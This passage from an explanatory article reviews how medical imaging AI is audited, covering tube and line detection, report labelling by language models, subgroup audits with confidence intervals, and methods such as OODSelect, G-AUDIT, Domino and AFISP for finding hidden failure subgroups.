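Company researchers have also published less favourable results. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) tested a later version on the same examinations. It detected whether a patient had a breathing tube, a feeding tube or a central line (a catheter leading to a large vein near the heart) with AUCs above 0.99. Its AUCs for judging whether the device was in the right place were lower, between 0.86 and 0.91.

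A radiologist and an intensive care doctor had labelled the type of each device. The detector flagged 14 of 23 badly placed lines that entered through the arm, compared with 25 of 32 that entered through the neck. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference. Tang and colleagues offer another plausible explanation, that arm lines are thinner and their tips can end up in unusual positions when they are badly placed.

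Other labels produced no useful score because the test set contained 51 tracheostomy tubes, all in the right place, and only two feeding tubes with a guide wire. Tang and colleagues noticed that the ten badly placed breathing tubes the detector missed were all in patients with another device in the gullet. They had not listed this combination. It may be a coincidence, since many patients on a breathing tube also have a feeding tube.

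### Finer labels from language models

Expert time is expensive, but language models can now do part of the labelling. According to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier software needed custom training for each task, whereas a large language model can work from a radiology report and written instructions.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o extracted labels for ten kinds of lines and tubes from chest X-ray reports, including the chest drains that researchers had once labelled by hand. Its F1 score was 0.94 out of 1 on 115 hand-labelled samples. F1 combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true findings it identifies.

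Small error rates add up when each report has many labels. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o filled in 25 to 29 labels for each report on an X-ray of the collarbone, elbow or thumb. It got 98.6% of the labels right, but only 71% to 86% of reports had every label right, depending on the body part and the hospital. The high accuracy also makes the labelling look better than it is, because most findings are absent from most reports.

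GPT-4o was particularly weak at detecting uncertainty. People found uncertain wording in 238 of the test reports, but GPT-4o detected it in only 147. *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) also found uncertain observations the hardest to label. Its system automatically accepts high-confidence labels, which covers 55% to 90% of reports, and sends the rest to an expert.

Accurate labels do not guarantee a good image classifier. Kreutzer and colleagues trained networks on GPT-4o's labels and tested them on images from two hospitals. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.95 for collarbone fractures, but from 0.47 to 0.70 for swelling or bruising around the collarbone.

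Some errors arise because the labels on the list are poorly defined. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 findings. On 100 reports that radiologists had also labelled, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 95.1%, compared with 93.8% for the dataset's original labels and 96.0% for a majority vote of three models. But for enlarged lymph nodes, GPT-5.4's labels differed from the original ones in a fifth of all reports. Radiologists reviewed 99 of these disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91. Often the original label was positive although the report mentioned only small nodes, and nobody had defined how large a node had to be to count as enlarged.

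Extraction scores are close to perfect when reports already follow a fixed form. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) extracted 14 items from each of 2,923 reports on suspected clots in the lung. The best language models had an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for eight radiologists copying out the same information. A combination of fixed rules and a language model reached 0.99 and cut the time from 32.2 hours to one hour. The 0.99 score is partly circular, because the researchers used the output of the same rules as the correct answer wherever the rules produced a valid entry. But a check of 400 such entries found no errors.

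In the largest effort so far, *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) sorted a whole hospital archive of 2.19 million reports into structured forms, using a model that hospitals can run on their own computers. At the reported speed, this would take one graphics processor about ten weeks. Junior radiologists checked 920 of the results and left 88.7% of the fields unchanged. They found content with no basis in the original report in 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. The model was worse at choosing forms, picking the best set for 74.4% of all reports and only 29.7% of those that covered several parts of the body.

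Two radiologists wrote the 150 forms, using a count of what appeared in 10,000 reports. This is a sensible way to cover common examinations, but it will tend to omit rare cases, including some that a hospital most needs to check.

Labelling errors also distort measured performance more in rare subgroups. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to study how such errors distort the measured performance of diagnostic models. A simple calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pneumothoraces have no drain, and that a language model labels drains correctly 95% of the time. The group it labels as undrained will contain 19 undrained cases and 49 drained ones. If a detector finds 60% of undrained cases and 99% of drained ones, its measured sensitivity in that group will be 88%, which hides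 most of the gap between undrained and drained cases.

Better extraction can't recover what the radiologist left out of the report. Radiologists may not mention a drain, and they usually don't mention the lettering on the film. All the scores above compare labels with reports or with other readings of the reports, not with the images.

Finer labels may not stop a network from using the wrong part of the image. In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 19 separate concepts, including chest drains and pneumothorax. A language model extracted the labels from reports, with a median F1 of 0.89. On X-rays from another hospital, the trained model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.973, but its attention map peaked on the pneumothorax in only 10% of cases (confidence interval 0% to 30%). The sample was small, and a thin rim of air is easy to miss. Attention maps are also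 weak evidence about what a model relies on, so the result justifies further tests but does not establish that the model used a shortcut.

### A longer list as a fuller reward

Similarly, when designers of reinforcement learning systems find that a reward omits something they care about, they add a term for it. For example, a penalty for stationary cars would have lowered the reward for parking on the slip road.

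Schema completion gives the accuracy a(g), in the notation used for models A and B, for every group on the list. That is enough to show model A's accuracy of 0.60 on untreated patients, but someone still has to set the clinical weights w(g).

We could avoid setting the weights by choosing the model with the best worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Under this rule we would choose model B, with 0.85. But the rule in effect gives all the weight to the lowest-scoring subgroup. In MURA, a similar rule would concentrate effort on degenerative joints, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think are unlikely to matter clinically.

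A listed group can also contain an unlisted subgroup on which the model performs poorly, just as the original label did. Model B's accuracy of 0.85 on untreated patients could be the average of 0.91 on nine tenths of them and 0.31 on the rest, since 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.85. A reward with more terms has the same limitation, because each term is an average over situations that the designers did not distinguish.

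The subgroup scores can become targets too. Homeyer and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being meaningful once people use it as a target, and they advise developers to use a test set only once, on the finished product. If developers keep adjusting a model until every listed subgroup passes, the scores no longer provide an independent check. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also warn that training a network on more examples of a weak subgroup can make it worse on others. If those others are not on the list, the scores will not show the decline.

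## Subgroup audits with recorded patient and scanner data

A subgroup audit measures a model's performance separately on groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age, sex, scanner or hospital. It takes much less work than schema completion because the labels already exist. But it can only find gaps between groups that can be told apart in the records, and many of these groups are so small that chance can create or hide a gap.

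### How an audit runs

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for auditing AI systems in health care. The auditor considers what errors a model could make in its clinical task, then looks for them. Liu and colleagues warn that people may miss these errors unless they search for them. They suggest reading through the model's mistakes, testing subgroups, and deliberately trying to make the model fail (adversarial testing).

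The auditor should choose the subgroup attributes before seeing any results. These should include scanner and hospital, because they leave traces in the image, and age and sex, because the same disease can look different in different patients. The auditor then splits the test set by each attribute and computes separate rates for missed cases and false alarms at the threshold the hospital will use.

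Someone must then make a clinical judgement about how large a gap is acceptable. Missing three more tension pneumothoraces in every hundred could matter more than missing 20 more cases of arthritis. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu said health staff could use an audit's results to make a system safer or withdraw it completely.

### Small groups and many comparisons

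The test set for the hip fracture network contained 38 subtle fractures, and the network's sensitivity for them was about 0.90. The nearest whole number of fractures is 34, which gives 0.895. Another 38 subtle fractures would probably give a slightly different figure. If the true sensitivity is s, the standard error of a sensitivity measured on 38 cases is √(s(1 − s)/38). A 95% confidence interval contains every value of s that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed figure:

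|0.895 − s| ≤ 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/38)

Solving this gives an interval from 0.76 to 0.96. A simpler textbook formula uses 0.895 in place of s under the square root and gives 0.80 to 0.99, but it is unreliable for small groups with a sensitivity close to 1.

The network could therefore be missing anywhere from one subtle fracture in 24 to one in four. The interval excludes the overall sensitivity of 0.981, so the gap is probably real, but it could be as small as two percentage points or as large as 22. To measure a sensitivity of 0.90 to within three percentage points, an auditor would need about 384 subtle fractures. Only 38 of the 643 fractures in this test set were subtle, so finding that many would take a total of about 6,500 fractures.

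Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model works equally well for everybody and an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An auditor who tested all 180 groups formed by pairs of ten yes-or-no attributes should expect about nine false alarms. The skin disease model described earlier had a p-value of 0.03 for one of four skin types. If it worked equally well for all four, the chance of at least one result that low in four independent comparisons would be about 11%.

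The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold for each would be 0.25%, and the interval for the subtle fractures would widen to 0.66–0.97. That still excludes 0.981, but a smaller gap would no longer count as significant. If more data are available, the auditor can instead use the first round to flag possible problem subgroups and retest only those on new cases.

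### Gaps between groups of patients

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms*, audited chest X-ray classifiers for underdiagnosis, where a model reports no finding for a patient who has one. They trained classifiers on three large public collections and on a combination of them. The classifiers underdiagnosed groups that already receive worse care, including women and Black patients, more often than other groups. The rates were higher still for some overlapping groups, such as Hispanic women.

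Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that this design could not establish underdiagnosis by the algorithm. The audit's training and test sets were random splits of the same collections, so their labels had the same biases. If radiologists' reports omit more findings for one group of patients, the labels will count some sick people in that group as healthy. A model will then be marked correct for repeating the omission and wrong for spotting the disease. The measured gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the real one. The objection doesn't show that the classifiers treated these groups equally well, but it means the audit needed a better measure of who was ill.

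Recorded attributes are also correlated. Breast density falls with age and varies by race, so a performance gap between age groups may be due to density. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such effects in mammography in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*. They trained a network to distinguish regions that a radiologist had marked as suspicious from normal regions of similar size and position. Its overall AUC was 0.975 on 13,390 test regions from 5,404 patients.

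| Suspicious regions | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.927 ± 0.008 |
| White patients | 0.918 ± 0.013 |
| Black patients | 0.931 ± 0.012 |
| Patients under 50 | 0.922 ± 0.014 |
| Patients over 70 | 0.928 ± 0.023 |
| Extremely dense breasts | 0.899 ± 0.046 |
| Confirmed cancers | 0.938 ± 0.063 |
| Architectural distortion | 0.810 ± 0.040 |

The largest gap by far was for architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, often without a visible lump. The network missed 19% of these regions, compared with about 6% of the others. An audit limited to race and age would have found differences of two percentage points at most. The interval for confirmed cancers, the most important group in the table, is too wide to tell whether the network does better or worse than average on them.

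Woo and colleagues then fitted a regression that estimated each attribute's association with missed regions while holding the others constant. Of 14 comparisons, 12 had been significant when they tested one attribute at a time. Only four of those remained significant in the regression, while architectural distortion became significant. Density was still associated with false alarms after adjustment, with odds 3.9 times as high in extremely dense breasts as in almost entirely fatty ones. Race and age no longer had a significant effect on false alarms.

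The researchers attribute the change to overlap between attributes, but some of it probably comes from the tests they used. For the one-at-a-time comparisons, they resampled the test set 200 times and ran a t-test on the results, treating each resample as a separate measurement. Resampling adds no patients, so this makes small differences look far more certain than they are. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between Black and White patients, but an ordinary comparison of the same two sensitivities gives about 0.08. The t-test also gave a p-value of 0.575 for architectural distortion, which is hard to reconcile with its gap being the largest in the table.

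The published risk ratio for architectural distortion, 1.037, also makes the problem look trivial. Converting an odds ratio into a risk ratio requires the comparison group's miss rate, but the published figure is consistent with using the share of that group's regions that were classified correctly. Using the miss rate, about 6%, turns the paper's odds ratio of 2.6 into a risk ratio of about 2.3.

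The adjusted gap helps a developer find the cause of the errors, while the unadjusted gap shows which patients the errors affect. If a network raises more false alarms for younger women because their breasts are denser, those women still go through the extra tests.

Once an audit has found a gap, developers can try to close it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such repairs still work at other hospitals. They studied models for X-ray, skin and eye images, using six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. The models used demographic shortcuts, and training methods designed to remove those shortcuts narrowed the gaps on data like the training data. But the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness there often lost that advantage on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information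 tended to be fairer in new settings. A small gap at the original hospital is therefore also a proxy, and developers who select models for it may not get fairness elsewhere.

### Why a good average at a second hospital is not enough

Testing on data from another hospital is a standard safeguard. When researchers test many models at two sites, those that do best at the first usually do best at the second, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Some have concluded from this that harmful spurious cues are rare, because a model that relied on them should do well at the first site and badly at the second.

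Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the average can hide the opposite pattern. Suppose there are two hypothetical models, C and D, and D is more accurate at the original hospital.

| | Accuracy on 77% of new cases | Accuracy on the other 23% | Overall accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
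| Model C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.754 |
| Model D | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.785 |

D is also better overall at the new hospital, but worse for more than three quarters of its patients. The overall result is better because D's large gain on the remaining patients outweighs its small loss on the majority.

The researchers' algorithm, OODSelect, searches for such a majority without using any recorded attributes. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning data that differ from the training data.) It works as follows:

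1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the original data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out cases from the same sources.
2. Run every model on every new case and record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Give each new case a selection weight between 0 and 1, and compute each model's accuracy on the weighted cases.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise r + λ(S − Σs)², where r is the correlation across models between original accuracy and weighted new accuracy, S is the number of cases wanted, Σs is the sum of the weights, and λ sets the penalty for selecting too many or too few.
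5. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public chest X-ray collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and on the new one was 0.86 across all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a selected set of 55,000. The table shows the largest selection in each dataset with a clearly negative correlation, which the researchers defined as −0.3 or lower.

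| New data | Cases | Largest selection with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, concludes from these results that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). The 75 percent figure is for chest X-rays and the 6 percent figure is for sketches. The claim goes further than the measurements, because a correlation of −0.60 means only that models with higher original accuracy tended to do worse on the selected images. It doesn't show that the best model was the worst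 on those images, or how many patients would get a wrong answer because that model was chosen.

Because OODSelect picks cases by how models fail, Salaudeen and colleagues tested whether it was simply collecting difficult ones. They also selected the cases that the models most often got wrong. On those, the correlation was close to zero, because good and bad models both fail on hard cases. On the cases OODSelect found, the better models did worse. Random selections of the same size kept the strong positive correlation.

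The algorithm might also have fitted the quirks of particular models. The final check guards against this by using models that were not used for selection. The negative correlation remained, though its strength changed, when the selection and checking models had entirely different architectures. The algorithm also did not simply pick images with one label, as it might have if the more accurate models were just more likely to label an image normal. Normal images made up 39% of the selection and 38% of the full set.

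These controls do not rule out differences in labelling as an explanation. The chest X-ray collections were not all labelled in the same way. If some kinds of image were labelled differently in the fifth collection than in the other four, the models that had best learned the original labels would do worst on those images, even if they used no spurious cue. Selecting the most misclassified cases controls for random labelling errors but not for systematic differences like this.

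Recorded attributes offer some clues about what the selected images had in common. The researchers found that these images differed significantly from the full set in patients' sex and race, disease of the lining around the lung, and the presence of support devices such as tubes and lines. The difference in support devices fits the chest drain explanation, but with so many images even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Captions and descriptions generated by AI models did not give consistent explanations for the selected sets.

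OODSelect is also impractical for a hospital checking a single product, because it needs at least hundreds of models trained on the same data. The researchers published its selections so that others can use them as ready-made tests.

### Auditing the data before training a diagnostic model

An audit can also start with the dataset. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method developed at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It ranks recorded attributes by how likely a model is to use them as shortcuts. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), applied the same idea to images alone.

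A shortcut has to predict the label, and the model has to be able to detect it in the input. G-AUDIT measures these two properties separately. An attribute's utility is its mutual information with the label, or how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label given attribute)

Here H is entropy, the lowest average loss a model could reach with the information it has. In the Munich X-rays, for example, knowing about drains lowered this loss for predicting pneumothorax from 0.546 to 0.394, so the mutual information is 0.152. Drenkow and colleagues adjust their figures for chance and for the number of categories, so this number isn't directly comparable with theirs.

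G-AUDIT measures detectability by training a separate network to predict the attribute from the image, then computing the mutual information between the network's predictions and the true values. G-AUDIT therefore involves training but needs no diagnostic model. When the disease affects the image, it trains one such network on the malignant cases and another on the benign ones. Otherwise, a single network might guess a patient's age by recognising a cancer that is more common in older people.

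They applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height is unrelated to cancer, but it can reveal which camera or clinic the image came from. The network could still recover the original height after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of one set of images from a cancer clinic and another from a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic uses a different camera and often puts a ruler beside the growth, so a model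 could learn to associate that camera and the ruler with cancer. Both would be missing when a patient takes a photo at home with a smartphone.

To estimate how much damage a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how well it predicted the label. They trained a classifier on each version, then tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark was as useful for predicting the label as the top-ranked attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case because it assumes that the network can detect the attribute perfectly and that the attribute's relationship with the disease reverses completely at the new hospital.

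The method also works on text and tables. In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty was a more useful predictor than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that learned the specialty could still produce gaps by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records used to predict death, one of the most detectable attributes was whether staff had taken the patient's temperature. A missing temperature reflects what staff did, as do the blood culture orders in the sepsis data.

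A high rank does not show that an attribute is a shortcut. Age, for example, could be a legitimate guide to cancer risk, and someone who knows the disease has to decide whether it is. Even if an attribute ranks low, a model may perform badly on some of the groups it defines. Skin colour has a utility of zero, so it would be useless as a shortcut for malignancy, but a model could still perform badly on dark skin because it had seen few examples, and G-AUDIT does not measure that.

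Drenkow and colleagues also write that their procedure would automatically detect problems such as chest drains in pneumothorax images. It could detect the drains only if the dataset recorded them, and CXR-14 did not. Every method based on recorded attributes has this limit, and the largest gaps may be between groups that nobody recorded.

### What regulators ask for and what developers report

Most medical imaging software in the United States reaches the market as a medium-risk device, after its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written by FDA staff, explains what the agency looks for. The test data should come from different patients and clinical sites than the training data, because a random split of one site's data makes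 the two sets too alike. The test set should also include enough cases from the relevant subgroups to analyse them separately, which by the calculation above could mean hundreds of cases per subgroup. Developers should also collect the data an auditor would need, including patient demographics, disease type, lesion size and the make of the scanner.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends reporting performance by subgroup. In Europe, the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to examine their data for possible biases.

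These tests matter a lot because few products go through clinical trials. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) argues that nobody can realistically run trials on the scale needed, so tests before deployment have to reveal more. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Most of the studies were observational, with small, uniform groups of patients and limited subgroup analyses.

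Public summaries of FDA decisions rarely include subgroup results. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined 130 devices in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* and found that only 17 had summaries mentioning performance in demographic subgroups. In a later review of 692 devices, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) found that 3.6% of the summaries gave study participants' race or ethnicity, and fewer than one in five gave their ages. Companies may have submitted more information to the FDA than it published. But a hospital that reads only the public summary often can't tell whether the test included enough elderly patients, or enough Black patients, for an audit to detect a gap in performance.

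## Searching for subgroups that nobody recorded

In automated subgroup discovery, an algorithm searches for groups of similar cases on which a model performs badly, even if nobody has recorded what those cases have in common. Machine-learning papers often call such a group a "slice". *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) summarises nine such methods, including its own, and most follow the same steps. A network first turns each case into a list of numbers, called its representation, so that similar cases get similar numbers. The algorithm sometimes compresses these numbers. It then sorts the cases into groups and ranks the groups by how badly the model does on them. A person looks through the worst group, guesses what its members share, and checks the guess.

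### From clusters to a suspected cue

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version in 2020. They took all the test images with a given label and ran k-means clustering on the numbers that the classifier computes for each image just before its final output. This method places k centres among the images, then repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its images, until the groups stop changing. For each k from 2 to 5, they picked the two clusters of more than 100 images each whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart.

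| Label | Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (CXR-14) | With a drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Carnivores (CIFAR-100) | Bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Abnormal limb (MURA) | Metalwork | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal limb (MURA) | Degenerative joints | 12% | 8% | 43% |

A radiologist who compared the two pneumothorax clusters would probably have noticed the chest drains. But the researchers already knew about the drains, so the result shows only that clustering can find a known cue.

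On MURA, the two clusters had almost the same make-up. Both 12% and 8% are far below 43%, so if all the figures describe the same cases, most of the degenerative joints were in neither cluster. In that case, the selection rule must have discarded most of the subgroup with the lowest AUC before anyone could look at it.

Olesen and colleagues used clustering to look for a cue that nobody had reported. They clustered the images with and without the disease separately, so that each group contained one kind of error. They ranked the groups by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probability and the right answer (1 or 0). For pneumothorax, the method found chest drains, which were already a known cue. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, they looked through the best- and worst-scoring groups and suspected that the cue was heart monitor cables. They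 then labelled 100 images from each group.

| Patients | Cables in the worst group | Cables in the best group |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

A network that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern, because it would do badly on patients who have cables without the disease. Testing the idea took only 400 labels. However, the researchers did not edit the cables out of any image, so the cables are still only a possible cause.

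The pneumothorax analysis may also explain a gap in AUC between men and women that ordinary audits had found. In the CheXpert collection, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. The AUC gap was significant on a test set with the natural share of drains (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers equalised that share (p > 0.1). An audit by sex could detect the gap but not its apparent cause, because the records did not show which patients had drains.

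### Grouping cases by appearance and error

K-means uses only the representation, so it may sort images by a difference that has nothing to do with the errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, include the errors in the grouping. Their algorithm chooses groups to maximise

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here P(j) is the share of cases in group j, zᵢ is the representation of case i, yᵢ is its label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. With γ = 0, the algorithm groups images by appearance alone. As γ rises, the members of a group must also share a label and a prediction, so images of collapsed lungs that the model classified as healthy tend to end up together. If γ is too high, the algorithm sorts cases only by type of error, and the images in a group may have nothing else in common.

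Domino takes its representations from a network trained on images paired with text, which gives similar representations to an image and a phrase that describes it. Domino can therefore suggest a name for a group by averaging the group's representations, subtracting the average for the group's most common label, and picking the phrase whose representation is closest to the result.

To evaluate Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each test had a model and a known group on which the model did worse, because the group was rare, had many wrong labels or lacked a cue that usually went with the label. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed almost two thirds. The researchers warn that such a tool could give its users a false sense of security.

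How well the search worked depended on where the representation came from. In the chest X-ray tests, representations from the classifier itself worked worst for rare and mislabelled groups but were competitive for spurious cues. This makes sense because a classifier that relies on a spurious cue, such as a chest drain, has to represent it, but may not represent what distinguishes a rare tumour it has learned little about.

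For spurious cues in photographs, Domino's grouping did worse than sorting each label's cases by whether the model classified them correctly. If a model relies heavily on drains, most of the pneumothoraces it misses will have no drain, so those misses already come close to matching the hidden subgroup.

### Large gaps that recorded attributes missed

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed the labels yᵢ from Domino's formula. A hospital could then group new patients before confirming their diagnoses, although it would still need the diagnoses to calculate accuracy in each group.

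They first tested the method on chest X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines, each correlated with the label. An audit that checked only for the lines missed the much larger performance gap caused by the tag. Without information about either mark, the method found groups whose accuracy matched that of the real hidden subgroups.

They then tried it on unaltered images, with a classifier for enlarged hearts and 22,281 test X-rays. The algorithm divided the X-rays into 15 groups. The classifier was around 90% accurate on most of them, but the algorithm consistently found some groups where accuracy was below 60%. Grouping the X-rays by the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex, other diseases and devices, did not produce any group with accuracy that low. The algorithm's groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity either.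 A hospital would therefore know that the classifier was failing on certain images, but not what to tell the doctors who use it.

In a collection of skin images, the method found a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers on which the classifier's accuracy was only 5%. To score that low, it must have flagged at least 680 of the harmless lesions as malignant. If it had flagged every lesion in the group, its accuracy would have been 2%. The group may therefore be little more than a list of lesions the classifier flagged, and most flagged lesions will be harmless when cancer is rare.

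Domino's formula uses the model's predictions to form groups, so it can gather the flagged cases together, while a group such as "women" always mixes flagged and unflagged cases. This weakens the comparison with recorded attributes. A fairer baseline would be groups formed from the predictions alone. The experiment with the artificial marks is better evidence for the method, because the researchers knew which groups it should find.

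### The worst subset of a given size

Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, search for combinations of recorded attributes on which a model does badly. Their method is called AFISP, developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. If W stands for a patient's recorded features and α for a share of the patients, AFISP looks for the set S of feature values that gives

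max E[loss | W in S], subject to P(W in S) = α

AFISP finds the subset of the test data, of size α, on which the model's expected loss is highest. OODSelect also selects cases by how models fail on them, but AFISP needs only one model and describes the cases it finds using recorded features.

The researchers applied AFISP to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features chosen by hand. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the 5% of stays where it performed worst. They set a minimum of 0.944, the AUC of a baseline model, and found that the worst 10% of stays fell below it. A second algorithm then searched for rules, with up to three features each, that described the patients in that 10%. After filtering, 13 subgroups remained, nine of them defined by more than one feature. Four are shown here.

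| Subgroup | Cases | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and non-specific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Non-specific lung disease without infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
| Transfer from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

The researchers report p-values below 0.0001 for all 13 subgroups, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. That can't be right for the third row, whose interval includes the minimum of 0.944. They compared 100 resampled AUCs with the minimum and seem to have counted each resample as a separate measurement, as the mammography study in the previous section did, which would explain the tiny p-values. This doesn't matter for the first two subgroups because they are far enough below the minimum.

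A low AUC within a subgroup also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is faulty. Patients with respiratory failure are all seriously ill, so ranking them is harder, even for a good model, than separating them from patients with minor complaints. But the researchers showed that the model could improve on the worst subgroup. Adding training cases from that subgroup raised its AUC and the AUC for all patients.

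An exhaustive search of all 34,716 groups defined by one or two features found 748 weak ones, including the 13 that AFISP found, but many of the 748 contained largely the same patients. In a simulation with one planted subgroup, the exhaustive search found it in 95% of 50 trials and AFISP found it in 83%. AFISP is faster, which matters because exhaustive search soon becomes impractical with thousands of features or with rules that combine more than two features.

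Both searches are limited to the 91 recorded features and can miss a group that barely appears in the test data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that if a model does badly on patients with HIV, AFISP could not detect the problem in a dataset with few or no such patients.

### Inferring missing attributes from the image

Hospitals often have images without the patient's age or any record of the camera. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, which estimates such attributes from the image. Separate networks predict, for instance, the probability that the patient belongs to each age group or that the image is of poor quality. CAPRA uses a small set of images with recorded attributes to correct over- or underconfident probabilities. It then estimates the loss for each value of each attribute, ignoring values that are too rare.

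The largest gap was 18.2 percentage points between age groups on retinal photographs, and 50.3 points between parts of the body on skin images. Recording attributes for 2% to 5% of the data gave most of the benefit for retinal photographs, so a hospital would not need to label many images.

CAPRA is closer to filling in a predefined list of attributes with little effort than to open-ended discovery. Someone still has to name the attributes and supply examples, so it would have found chest drains only if "drain" had been on the list. It also scores attributes one at a time, because combining them could leave too few cases in each subgroup, so it can miss the combinations AFISP looks for.

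### Chance, leftovers and missing information

Some of the gaps between discovered groups will be due to chance. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for everybody, and an algorithm sorts 1,500 cases at random into 15 groups of 100. The standard deviation of a group's accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or three percentage points. The best and worst groups will then differ by about ten points on average. With 22,281 images in 15 equal groups, the expected difference is less than three points. The 30-point gap in the enlarged-heart study is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, unless the worst groups were tiny.

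Bissoto and colleagues also guarded against chance findings by fitting the groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another. Another safeguard is to compare the groups with random ones, as in the shuffled-label check on CIFAR-100.

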